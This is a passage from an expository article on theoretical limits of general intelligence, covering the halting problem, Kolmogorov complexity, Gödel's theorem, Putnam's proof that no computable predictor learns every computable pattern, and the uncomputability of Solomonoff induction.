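# Theoretical limits on general intelligence: what computability and provability results rule out

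## What a universal theory of intelligence would be, and the tools for stating its limits

Theoretical limits on general intelligence are theorems about what no computer program can learn and what nobody can prove about the programs that do learn. They come from mathematical logic and from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve. The subject developed around two idealised learners. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff found a method that rapidly learns to predict any sequence of symbols with a computable source, and in the late 1990s Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an ideal agent that also acts. Both can be defined in a few lines of mathematics, but no computer can run either of them.

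People hope that a universal theory of intelligence will give one short, general account of learning from which a learner for any environment follows. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write that optimal intelligence is arguably nothing more than optimal inductive inference (drawing the best conclusions from incomplete observations) combined with optimal decision making. They credit Solomonoff with the inference and decision theory with the rest. Shane Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives a more practical motive: researchers study these uncomputable models partly in the hope that the models will guide them towards powerful computable ones. He called the methods produced this way so far "a mere shadow" of the theories behind them, and wanted to know whether researchers had not yet found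 the right way to convert theory into method or had run into a more fundamental problem. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, had already asked this question about prediction alone.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of "universal" in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). A predictor is universally reliable if its predictions eventually become correct on every pattern a program could generate, and universally optimal if it does about as well as any predictor a person could program, whatever the data. Universal reliability amounts to a general solution only if nature generates its data computably, which is hard to check, whereas optimality requires only that our own methods be computable, which is much easier to accept.

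### Three things a limit might rule out

An impossibility theorem could rule out an elegant theory of intelligence, a proof that a method works, or a machine that is general enough in practice. These are easy to confuse, and a theorem that rules out one may not rule out the others.

A theory is elegant if its complete statement is short, measured in bits. It is constructive if it amounts to a program one could run given enough time and memory. Solomonoff's theory is elegant but not constructive, so a theorem that excludes only theories with both properties does not rule it out.

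A proof that a method works shows, from already accepted axioms, that a particular program learns everything in some stated class. Many programs may work even though nobody can prove it. Legg argues that very powerful predictors exist, but that beyond a certain level of power, nobody can prove that any particular predictor is that powerful.

The practical target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that performs about as well as people over the whole range of intellectual tasks. Such a machine doesn't need a short theory or a proof behind it, and it doesn't have to learn every computable pattern, since people don't. Human brains arose without a theory or a proof, which is at least a reason not to conclude quickly that a general machine is impossible if there is no elegant theory of intelligence.

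### Programs, universal machines and the halting problem

Stating any of these limits exactly requires an exact definition of a program. The usual one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in a 1936–37 paper. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes them one at a time, and a finite table of instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, Turing intended these simple abstract devices to help investigate the extent and limits of what can be computed. Legg points out that an ordinary computer with infinite memory that never broke down would be technically equivalent.

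Turing argued that the functions one can calculate by a mechanical, step-by-step procedure are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute, and Alonzo Church independently made an equivalent claim. Tamburrini (1998) explains in *Turing machines* that people interpret results about Turing machines as absolute limits on computing agents because of this identification. The identification is a thesis rather than a theorem because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion.

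A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer. A program is a finite text, so one can number all programs and build a machine that takes a number *i* and an input *x*, recovers program *i*, and runs it on *x*. A machine this general must include some programs that never finish, for a standard reason that Sterkenburg gives. Suppose a machine U could run exactly the programs that always finish, and always finished itself. Then the function g(x) = U(x, x) + 1 would also come from a program that always finishes, so it would have some number *i* on U's list. Program *i* on input *i* would then have to give both U(i, i) and U(i, i) + 1, which is impossible, so there is no such U. This is a diagonal argument, which defeats a method by building a case that does the opposite of whatever the method gives.

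The halting problem is the task of writing one program that takes any program *p* and any input *x* and always reports correctly whether *p* finishes on *x*. Turing proved that no such program can exist. If such a program H existed, we could use it to write a program D that takes a program *p* as input and runs H to check whether *p* finishes when given its own text. D loops forever if H reports that *p* finishes, and stops if H reports that *p* loops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports about it. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

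If a program halts, running it will eventually show that it does, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will run forever. A program can therefore list all the halting programs one by one, but no program can decide for every program whether it will ever appear on the list.

### Three grades of computability

Because of this lopsidedness, "uncomputable" covers cases of quite different severity, and the theories of ideal learning depend on the differences.

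A quantity is *computable* if a program that always finishes can produce it exactly or, for a number with endless digits, to any requested accuracy. For example, the probability that *t* tosses of a fair coin give one particular sequence is 2 to the power −*t*, which a program can calculate for any sequence.

A quantity is *semi-computable* if a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value. For example, suppose a quantity equals 1 if a certain program halts and 0 if it does not. We can estimate it by starting at 0, running the program, and changing the estimate to 1 if the program halts. The estimate never falls and is eventually correct, but while it is 0, we can't tell whether it will stay there. Legg, who calls such quantities "enumerable", stresses that we never know how far the current lower bound is from the true value. If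 another program also approximates the value from above, we can bound the remaining error by the gap between the two estimates, so the quantity is computable.

A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can produce estimates that may go up and down but eventually settle on the true value, with no sign of when they have done so. Sterkenburg's example is Solomonoff induction, which predicts by a weighted mixture of all programs, with more weight on the shorter ones. The probability that the mixture assigns to a whole string is semi-computable, meaning that a program can approximate it with estimates that only rise. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the probability of the string so far with a 1 added, divided by the probability of the string so far. The estimate of this quotient goes up when the estimate of the numerator rises and down when the estimate of the denominator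 rises. Anyone using the prediction would have to stop the approximation at some point without knowing how good it was.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Calling a theory short, or a pattern simple, requires a measure of length that does not depend on how wordy its author was. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine U. In symbols, for a string *x*,

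K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

For a finite string the program must print the string and stop. For an endless sequence it must go on writing the sequence forever.

The program "print 01 five hundred times" produces a thousand alternating bits, 010101…. Only the number 500, which takes nine bits, depends on the length of the string, so a program for a million alternating bits would be only about ten bits longer. A program for a thousand tosses of a fair coin can always write out the results inside a print instruction, which takes a little over a thousand bits. Almost certainly no program is much shorter, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one result in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than the result itself.

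A sequence can look irregular without being complex. Legg compares a one-line program that prints 1s forever with a program that prints the digits of π, which he says is at least ten times as long. The π program is still very short, even though its output is endless and has no apparent pattern.

The definition uses a fixed universal machine, U, and a different machine can give a string a different complexity. If V is another universal machine, some program makes U behave like V. With that program in front of any program written for V, U produces the same output as V. So the complexities of a string on the two machines differ by at most a constant, which depends on U and V but not on the string. This is the invariance theorem, and people often cite it as showing that Kolmogorov complexity is objective.

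Sterkenburg is less comfortable with the constant, because for any given string the difference between two machines can be made as large as one likes by choosing the machines afterwards. A universal machine could have those particular thousand coin tosses wired in, so that a one-bit program prints them and they are simpler on that machine than the alternating bits. The difference per symbol does vanish if the two machines are fixed first and the strings get longer and longer. The elegance of a theory also depends on the choice of machine. Saying that one theory takes 300 bits and another 400 means little unless the machine is specified, whereas a claim that the required length grows without bound holds on every machine.

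No program computes K. The obvious method would be to run all programs shorter than *x* and see which of them print it. Some will still be running when one looks, and because of the halting problem there is no general way to tell whether one of those will eventually print *x* and stop. The search therefore gives only upper bounds, which can fall as more programs finish. Compression software also gives only upper bounds, because a compressed file shows that a short description exists but doesn't rule out a shorter one.

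This shows only that one method fails, but a short argument shows that every method must. Suppose some program could compute K. Then for any number *n*, one could write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, prints the first string whose complexity exceeds *n*, and stops. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of up to *n* bits. The search program consists of fixed text plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write, or about twenty bits when *n* is a million. So once *n* is large enough, a program much shorter than *n* bits prints a string that no program of *n* bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

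### Formal systems and Gödel's first theorem

Stating the limits on proof also requires an exact definition of proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from them, where a mechanical procedure can recognise an axiom and check each use of a rule. A program can therefore check any proposed proof and list all the system's proofs one by one. The system is consistent if it does not have proofs of both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it has a proof of the statement or of its negation.

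Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it, any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements one can neither prove nor disprove in the system. The arithmetic condition is needed because some weaker systems are complete, including the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and Tarski's theory of the real numbers.

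The theorem concerns what can be derived within one particular system. It does not show that some truths have no proof at all, a common reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misunderstanding. Any statement that lacks a proof in one system has a trivial proof in another that adopts it as an axiom, but one then needs some reason to believe the axiom, and the enlarged system is also incomplete. Axioms that are already accepted do not always suffice either. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, but if they are consistent, some truths of arithmetic cannot be derived from them. A claim that nobody can prove a learning method works therefore needs to specify the axioms.

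### Why prediction is the test case

Most of the theorems in this literature are about predictors, not intelligent agents. A predictor is a rule that takes the symbols seen so far and predicts the next one, or gives probabilities for it. The symbols are usually bits, which loses no generality because measurements, music and satellite images can all be stored as strings of bits.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend the choice of sequence prediction by arguing that any problem of inductive inference can be converted into it. A classification task, for example, becomes a sequence in which each example is followed by its label, and the problem is to predict what comes after a new example. They also hold that, for a decision-maker, a model of past data is useful only for what it implies about future data. Legg adds that an agent choosing actions for future reward has to predict, explicitly or implicitly,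 which actions will bring it, so limits on predictors also apply to agents. For example, suppose an environment rewards each correct guess of the next bit. An agent that does well in every environment must do well in this one, so it must contain a predictor. However, a guarantee for predictors does not automatically extend to agents.

A predictor has no influence on what it observes. Legg's examples are predicting the movement of the planets and, for an investor too small to affect prices, predicting the stock market. In chess, a player's moves change what happens next. Legg uses this distinction to criticize the C-Test, an intelligence test that José Hernández-Orallo built from sequence puzzles graded by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. One puzzle of complexity 9 gives the sequence a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. People's scores on the test correlate with their IQ scores.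 But Legg, who takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, objects that a machine could score very highly by being an excellent sequence predictor and still be unable to cope with problems that require interaction.

The set-up also ignores limits on time, memory and data. In Legg's definition, a predictor learns to predict an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. The number of errors can be arbitrarily large, and nobody needs to know when the last one has occurred. A predictor that is wrong for the first trillion symbols and right ever after counts as having learned just as well as one that is wrong twice. Legg also allows the predictor unlimited computation and storage. These generous terms make an impossibility theorem stronger, because anything it rules out with unlimited resources is also impossible with limited ones.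 But a theorem that some predictor succeeds on these terms is no evidence that anyone could use it.

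## Putnam's proof that no computable method learns every computable pattern

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published the first proof that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern. It was an objection to his fellow philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had been working on a logic of inductive reasoning since 1942.

### Carnap's inductive logic

Deductive logic deals with evidence that guarantees a conclusion. Carnap wanted a similar theory for evidence that only supports one. His 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic* described a degree of confirmation c(h, e), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far evidence *e* implies hypothesis *h*. Each possible state of the world has a weight, and a value of 3/4 means that *h* is true in states that make up three quarters of the total weight of the states that fit *e*. Carnap regarded such values as facts of logic that depend on the meanings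 of *h* and *e*, not on further observation.

The predictions then depend on the weights. Suppose there are four objects, each either red or not, which makes 16 possible states, and the first three turn out to be red. If all 16 states have the same weight, the probability that the fourth is red is still 1/2, because it is red in one of the two remaining states. Someone using these weights would never learn from experience. Carnap's function c\* instead gives equal weight to each possible number of red objects, from none to four, and divides that weight equally among the states with that number. The state with four red objects gets 1/5, and each of the four states with exactly three gets 1/20. After three red objects, the probability that the fourth is red is therefore 1/5 divided by (1/5 + 1/20), which is 4/5.

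For a single property, c\* agrees with Laplace's rule, an older formula that assigns probability (ones + 1)/(n + 2) to the next symbol being 1 after *n* symbols. Carnap didn't claim that c\* was the best possible function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he later described ever larger families of acceptable functions, including one in 1952 whose members differ in how fast their predictions approach the observed frequencies.

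### Putnam's two conditions

In his 1963 essay *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam argued that no definition of degree of confirmation can achieve what a reasonably good judge of evidence achieves without one. In a radio lecture the same year, he treated a system of inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. If there were one correct degree of confirmation, a machine that predicted with it would be the cleverest possible. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, quotes Putnam's incredulous comment on this idea: "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)." Putnam accused Carnap only of making an assumption that implied this, not of believing it.

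Putnam put the objects in a fixed order, so that observing them amounts to reading a sequence of bits, with 1 for red and 0 for not red. He then set two conditions:

- *Detection.* On every computable sequence, the probability that the method gives to the symbol that actually comes next must eventually rise above one half and stay there.
- *Computability.* The method must itself be computable. Putnam originally asked for slightly less: for any computable pattern, one must be able to calculate how many more confirming cases would bring the probability above one half. Later authors mostly use the simpler version.

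The detection condition requires very little confidence and has no deadline. Putnam defended it by arguing that if the objects at the prime-numbered positions were red and the rest were not, scientists would eventually notice, so an adequate reconstruction of their reasoning should detect the pattern too.

### The proof

Suppose that P is a computable predictor. We can use it to write a program that generates a sequence as follows.

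1. Run P on the empty sequence to get its probability that the first symbol is 1.
2. Write 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise.
3. Run P on everything written so far, apply the same test to its new probability, and continue forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, because the program that generates it consists of P and a few extra lines. But P never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it fails the detection condition. Since P could be any computable predictor, no method meets both conditions. Legg later used the fact that the program is only slightly longer than P to show that very general predictors must be complex.

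The proof needs a small change if a program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, because it may then be impossible to tell whether a value is exactly one half. We can calculate each probability to within 0.01 and apply the test to the estimate. P's exact probability for the chosen symbol is then never above 0.51, so P still never assigns a high probability to the right answer.

Once P is fixed, so is the whole sequence, and a natural process unrelated to P could produce it. The proof doesn't assume an opponent who watches P and reacts to it.

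### Laplace's rule as an example

The construction gives a very simple sequence when used against Laplace's rule. The table shows the first six steps. It uses the usual logarithmic loss, −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave to the symbol that came next, so a certain and correct prediction has zero loss and a probability of one half has a loss of one bit.

| Seen so far | Probability of 1 | Next symbol | Loss in bits |
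|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

Whenever the sequence so far has equally many 0s and 1s, Laplace's rule gives both symbols the same probability, and the next symbol is 0. The rule then gives 1 the lower probability, so the next symbol is 1 and the counts are equal again. The sequence is therefore 010101… forever. Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every symbol and about 103 bits on the first hundred, slightly more than the 100 bits lost by giving each symbol a probability of one half every time. A simple predictor that always predicts alternating symbols, starting with 0, loses nothing.

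The rule fails because it counts the 1s and ignores their order. We could improve it by keeping separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. The improved rule soon learns the alternating sequence, but applying the same construction to this rule gives a new sequence, 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever. On that sequence, the improved rule again loses at least one bit per symbol. Each improvement of this kind gives a rule that fails on another sequence.

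### Why there is no best learning machine

For any machine T, another machine, T′, can learn the sequence that defeats T. T′ predicts the symbols of this sequence until the data disagree with it, then switches permanently to T's predictions. On any other sequence, T′ behaves like T after finitely many steps, so it also learns everything that T learns. But T′ is computable, so another sequence defeats it. Putnam concluded that there is no cleverest learning machine, since for every machine there is another that learns everything it can and more.

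Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls this a "better-but-no-best" result and discusses it alongside "evil twin" results, in which two methods succeed in non-overlapping sets of cases. A simple example is T and a machine that always predicts the opposite. If one makes only finitely many errors on a sequence, the other is wrong on all but finitely many symbols.

Belot also asks how common failure is. Suppose a method always predicts either 0 or 1 and makes only finitely many errors on some sequence. After the last error, every symbol matches the method's prediction, so the sequence up to that error determines the rest. There are only countably many finite strings (one could number them all), so the method learns only countably many of the uncountably many sequences. This holds even for methods that no program can carry out. Putnam's theorem is more surprising because its sequences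 all come from programs, and there are only countably many programs too.

### Calibrated forecasts

A weather forecaster who cannot be nearly certain about tomorrow can still aim to be calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. In 1985 David Oakes argued that no forecasting method is calibrated on every possible sequence of data. A. P. Dawid commented on Oakes's paper in "The impossibility of inductive inference" and, according to Sterkenburg, concluded that there is no universal algorithm for induction.

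Putnam's construction shows why. The sequence it builds against a forecaster has a 1 on every day when the forecast probability of a 1 was below one half, and a 0 on every day when it was one half or more. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and in that group the average forecast always differs from the actual frequency of 1s by at least one half.

This test checks forecasts on groups of days that a program can pick out, which is stricter than checking the overall average. On 010101…, the forecasts from Laplace's rule approach one half, and half of the symbols are 1s, so the rule looks well calibrated overall. But on every day when its forecast is below one half, the symbol is a 1.

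In the same year another statistician, Mark Schervish, remarked in a comment cited by Sterkenburg that, as far as he knew, nature is not bound by the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. Data from a computable source are already a favourable case for the forecaster. Assuming such a source does not save the forecaster, because the construction uses only computable data.

### Gold and Barzdin on learning in the limit

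Putnam's theorem leaves open which sets of patterns a computable method can learn. E. Mark Gold and Janis Barzdin studied this question in the following decade for learning "in the limit", which, like Legg's definition, requires only that a learner be right from some point on.

In Gold's 1967 version, the learner guesses the number of a program that generates the data, and succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct number. Barzdin studied prediction of the next symbol. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives a proof of Barzdin's main result, which is that a program that always answers can learn every sequence in a set exactly when the set is part of some *computable list*. A list is computable if a single program can produce any symbol of any sequence on it.

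If a predictor always answers, the set of sequences it learns must be part of such a list. A single program can generate, for every finite string, the sequence that begins with that string and continues with the predictor's own guesses. These sequences include every one the predictor learns, because a learned sequence consists of a string that ends at the predictor's last error, followed by correct guesses.

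To see why every such list is learnable, predict with the first sequence on the list that agrees with the data so far. Only finitely many wrong sequences come before the right one, and the data eventually rule each of them out. (To make sure that there is always a match, we can add to the list every finite string followed by endless 0s.)

Another diagonal argument shows that no computable list contains all computable sequences. Flipping the first symbol of the first sequence, the second symbol of the second, and so on gives a computable sequence that is not on the list. This result implies Putnam's theorem for predictors that always answer, and also yields a description of what those predictors can learn. Manuel and Lenore Blum showed that a set of sequences is part of a computable list exactly when, in a certain sense, programs can compute all its members quickly.

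A program that sometimes runs forever without answering can learn some sets of sequences that no program that always answers can learn. One such set is the self-describing sequences. A sequence is self-describing if it begins with *k* 0s and then a 1, and program number *k* generates it. A learner can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, count the 0s, and run the program with that number. It makes one error on each self-describing sequence, but if the numbered program never finishes, the learner never answers either.

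This example relies on a coding trick, but in 1975 Karlis Podnieks found a method that doesn't and that works, in a weaker sense, on every computable sequence. After *n* symbols, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ *n* in parallel until one reproduces all the data and outputs a further symbol, which becomes the prediction. If program N generates the sequence, it is among the candidates once *n* reaches 2^N, and from then on the method always produces a prediction. Each wrong prediction eliminates a program, so the method makes at most about log₂ *n* errors, or about twenty in the first million symbols. It may never stop making errors, but the proportion of wrong predictions falls to zero.

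Podnieks had also proved that no program, even one that may fail to answer, makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence. This rules out a universal learner of Gold's kind too, because a learner that settled on a correct program could run it to predict every later symbol. A program that always answers cannot match even Podnieks's weaker success, because reversing each of its guesses in turn produces a computable sequence on which it is wrong every time.

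### How the no-free-lunch theorems differ

People often cite Putnam's theorem together with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. The no-free-lunch theorems concern an average over all possible cases. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with the example of someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing from the earlier days. Every method is always right in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and always wrong in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate of one half. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

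Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this conclusion depends on treating all histories as equally likely, which already assumes that the past is no evidence about the future. Carnap rejected the same equal weighting because it kept the probability of a fourth red object at 1/2. They argue that Wolpert needs to justify the assumption and has not done so. They accept a weaker claim that doesn't involve averages: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well.

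Putnam's theorem is a case of this weaker claim, but unlike the averaging theorems, it depends on computability. The averaging theorems apply to every rule for guessing, whether or not a program can carry it out. Putnam's conclusion would be false without the requirement that the method be computable, because a method could then use a list of all computable sequences, always predict with the first that fits the data, and learn every one of them. No program can produce that list, but it exists as a mathematical object.

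Wolpert's and Putnam's results also concern different kinds of sequences. Wolpert's equal weighting of histories, extended to infinite sequences, gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no program can generate. A defender of a learning method can reply that the world is more regular than that. This reply doesn't work against Putnam, because a program can generate each of the sequences in his proof.

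### Replies to Putnam

Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume any order among the objects, and that he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He thought no physicist would take a law about prime-numbered positions seriously. Restricting the laws this way avoids the theorem, since the deterministic laws of finite span are part of a computable list and some computable predictor learns them all. But it gives up the goal of learning every computable pattern, and c\* still fails because it doesn't learn 010101…, which follows a law of finite span.

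Putnam himself suggested a method that depends on the hypotheses people have proposed so far. It always accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually accept it and never abandon it, because only finitely many rivals were proposed earlier and the data will refute the false ones. Putnam thought this showed that scientists can do something that a function of Carnap's kind cannot.

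Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that Putnam's method only moves the difficulty to the supply of hypotheses. No program can supply every computable hypothesis, so a complete supply must come from an uncomputable source. If Putnam's method may draw on such a source, it is unclear why Carnap's may not. Sterkenburg strengthens the objection by showing that Carnap's functions can use proposed hypotheses in the same way, by giving each one some initial probability and averaging their predictions. Both general methods can accommodate any computable hypothesis, but no single computable version of either can learn them all. The theorem therefore does not favour Putnam's method over Carnap's.

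Another response is to ask only that a method succeed whenever some other method does. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction on these grounds, while accepting that nobody can guarantee its success. This works very well for a limited pool of methods. Suppose we average the predictions of eight methods, starting with a weight of 1/8 on each and raising the weights of those that predict well. The average gives any sequence at least 1/8 of the probability that each method gives it, so its total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however long the sequence is. If the alternating predictor is in the pool, the average loses at most 3 bits on the whole of 010101….

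This does not extend to a pool of all computable predictors. If the average over that pool were computable, Putnam's construction would give a sequence on which the average lost at least one bit per symbol. The pool would contain a predictor that predicted the sequence perfectly and lost nothing, so the difference between their losses would eventually exceed any fixed number of bits. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by widening the pool to include semi-computable methods.

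The theorem also applies to people if human learning is computable, as Belot presumes. For each person, there would then be a computable sequence that the person would never learn to predict, even with unlimited time and memory. The same would hold for the whole scientific community if its methods, including how it invents hypotheses, were computable. No human would then meet Putnam's detection condition, and his appeal to what good scientists can do would not support it. One could keep the condition by claiming that the invention of hypotheses is uncomputable, but Sterkenburg asks how we would know this.

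## Solomonoff's universal predictor and why it cannot be computed

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff set out to describe an "optimum" learning machine, one that predicts at least as well as any other anyone might propose. Sterkenburg shows that Solomonoff took from Carnap the problem of determining how strongly a long string of symbols supports each possible next symbol. Solomonoff's answer was to average the predictions of all programs. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous in 1970 and 1971. The resulting predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's theorem no program can compute it.

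### The mixture and its guarantee

A *measure* gives every finite string a probability, and the probability of a string equals the sum of the probabilities of its two one-symbol extensions. Suppose we have a pool of measures μ₁, μ₂, … and give each a positive weight, w(1), w(2), …, with a total of at most one. The mixture ξ gives a string *x* the probability

ξ(x) = w(1) μ₁(x) + w(2) μ₂(x) + …

Its predicted probability that a 1 follows *x* is ξ(x1) / ξ(x).

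A simple mixture might contain three measures: endless 0s with weight 1/4, the alternating sequence 0101… with weight 1/4, and fair coin tosses with weight 1/2. After a single 0, the mixture gives 0 and 1 the same probability. If a 1 comes next, endless 0s are ruled out, and the mixture gives 0 a probability of 5/6 for the next symbol. If that 0 appears, the mixture gives 1 a probability of 9/10 for the symbol after it.

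The sum for ξ(x) includes the term w(i) μᵢ(x), and none of the other terms is negative. Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x) for every string x.

This property is called *dominance*. A predictor's total logarithmic loss on a string is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the whole string, so dominance means that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μᵢ by at most −log₂ w(i). The 3-bit limit for eight equally weighted methods is an example of this bound. If μᵢ has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μᵢ by at most 100 bits, which over a million symbols averages a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol. If μᵢ also predicts the sequence perfectly, the mixture can give the right symbol a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each such symbol adds at least one bit to its loss.

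The bound holds on every string, whatever produced it, and for any choice of positive weights. The usual choice gives a measure μ the weight 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. These weights add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of another. A series of coin tosses has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of beginning with a particular program of *n* bits. Since the tosses can begin with only one of the programs, these chances add up to at most one.

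### Why the mixture is not in its own pool

Solomonoff wanted to combine every computable measure into a single mixture. There are only countably many such measures, so the mixture is mathematically well defined, and it predicts about as well as any predictor a person could program. But it is not computable, and so is not one of the measures it combines. If it were computable, Putnam's construction would give a computable sequence on which it fell ever further behind one of those measures.

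The pool of computable measures is difficult to list because some programs that seem to compute a measure run forever on some string without giving a probability. The halting problem is undecidable, so no program can remove exactly these programs from the list.

Levin's solution was to include machines that may stop producing output. These machines read a stream of coin tosses and write a stream of symbols that they cannot erase. The probability of *x* under such a machine is the chance that its output begins with *x*. Suppose a machine writes a 0 and then reads one toss. On heads it writes 0s forever, and on tails it writes a 1 and then runs forever without writing anything else. The string 01 has probability 1/2, but 010 and 011 both have probability 0, so half of the total probability is lost. In a *semi-measure*, the probabilities of a string's one-symbol extensions may add up to less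 than the probability of the string itself.

A program can list all of Levin's machines, including the ones that stall, so there is a universal machine U that can imitate any of them. Solomonoff's M(x) is the chance that U's output begins with *x* when its input consists of coin tosses. In symbols,

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p that make U write x,

where a program is minimal if U would not write *x* after reading only part of it. Shorter programs weigh more because coin tosses are more likely to produce them, and each extra bit halves the chance.

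M is semi-computable. We can estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length of p) whenever a minimal program *p* finishes writing *x*, so the estimate only rises. M is also a mixture of all semi-computable semi-measures, including itself. It therefore dominates each of them, which means that the probability it gives any string is at least a constant times the probability that the other semi-measure gives it. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) give this constant in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. If a 100-bit code makes U imitate another machine, M gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the other machine gives it.

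This solution depends on the leaks. If a measure has no leaks, the probability of 010 is one minus the total probability of the other seven strings of length three. Lower bounds on those seven then give an upper bound on the eighth, so a semi-computable measure without leaks is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it. With leaks, lower bounds on the other strings no longer give a usable upper bound. Someone building Putnam's sequence against M could not always tell whether M's prediction was above or below one half, and so could not always write the next symbol.

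### How fast it learns

M's guarantees are strong for a sequence that a short program can generate. Rathmanner and Hutter measure M's error at each step as one minus the probability it gives the correct symbol. Over an infinite sequence of complexity 100, these errors add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. For a source that involves chance, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

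The bound limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a picture of about a million bits, repeated forever. The total bound allows for about a million errors, but a different bound shows that few remain after one complete copy of the picture.

Some of M's predictions are odd. After *n* 1s in a row, M assigns a probability of roughly 2 to the power −K(n) to the next bit being 0. It therefore assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million is a simpler number. Both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the pattern, arguing that simple numbers matter more often in the world.

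### Why the predictions are harder to compute than the probabilities

M(x) is the probability of a whole string, but a forecaster needs the probability of the next symbol, which is a quotient of two such values. Leike and Hutter first proved that these predictions, unlike M, are not semi-computable, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If they were, Levin's solution would give a predictor that was the best among semi-computable predictors.

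Suppose that a program could approximate M's predicted probability of a 1 from below. We could then generate a sequence as follows.

1. Take the strings 1, 11, 111, … and run the approximation on all of them in parallel, until for one of them the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds one half.
2. Write that string, followed by a 0.
3. Repeat the search with the strings that extend everything written so far by 1, 11, 111, …. Write the one that succeeds, add another 0, and continue forever.

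Every search ends. The symbols written so far, followed by endless 1s, form a computable sequence. M learns every computable sequence, so the probability it assigns to another 1 must eventually exceed one half. If an estimate exceeds one half, the true value does too, because the estimates never fall.

The result is an infinite computable sequence of runs of 1s broken by single 0s. Just before each 0, M assigns a probability above one half to a 1, so each 0 adds more than one bit to M's total loss. The loss therefore grows without limit, because there are infinitely many 0s. But because some program generates this sequence, dominance limits M's total loss on it to a fixed number of bits. This contradiction shows that the predictions are not semi-computable.

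The proof fails if the estimates can go down as well as up. An estimate could pass one half, end the search, and later fall back. The sequence would then have a 0 where M had correctly predicted one.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, reached the same conclusion from a more surprising result. There is a sequence in which every second symbol repeats the one before it, yet M never becomes permanently confident about the repeats, a pattern any person would notice. This failure does not contradict M's guarantees, because the sequence as a whole is not computable. M's total loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the loss of a predictor that knows about the repeats and guesses the other symbols at random, so M must recover on the other symbols what it loses on the repeats.

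### Four versions and their levels

The leaks also make M awkward to interpret. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that an agent whose beliefs violate the axioms of probability will accept bets certain to lose money. For example, if an agent's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 0.9, it will accept 90 cents for a pair of bets that together always pay a dollar.

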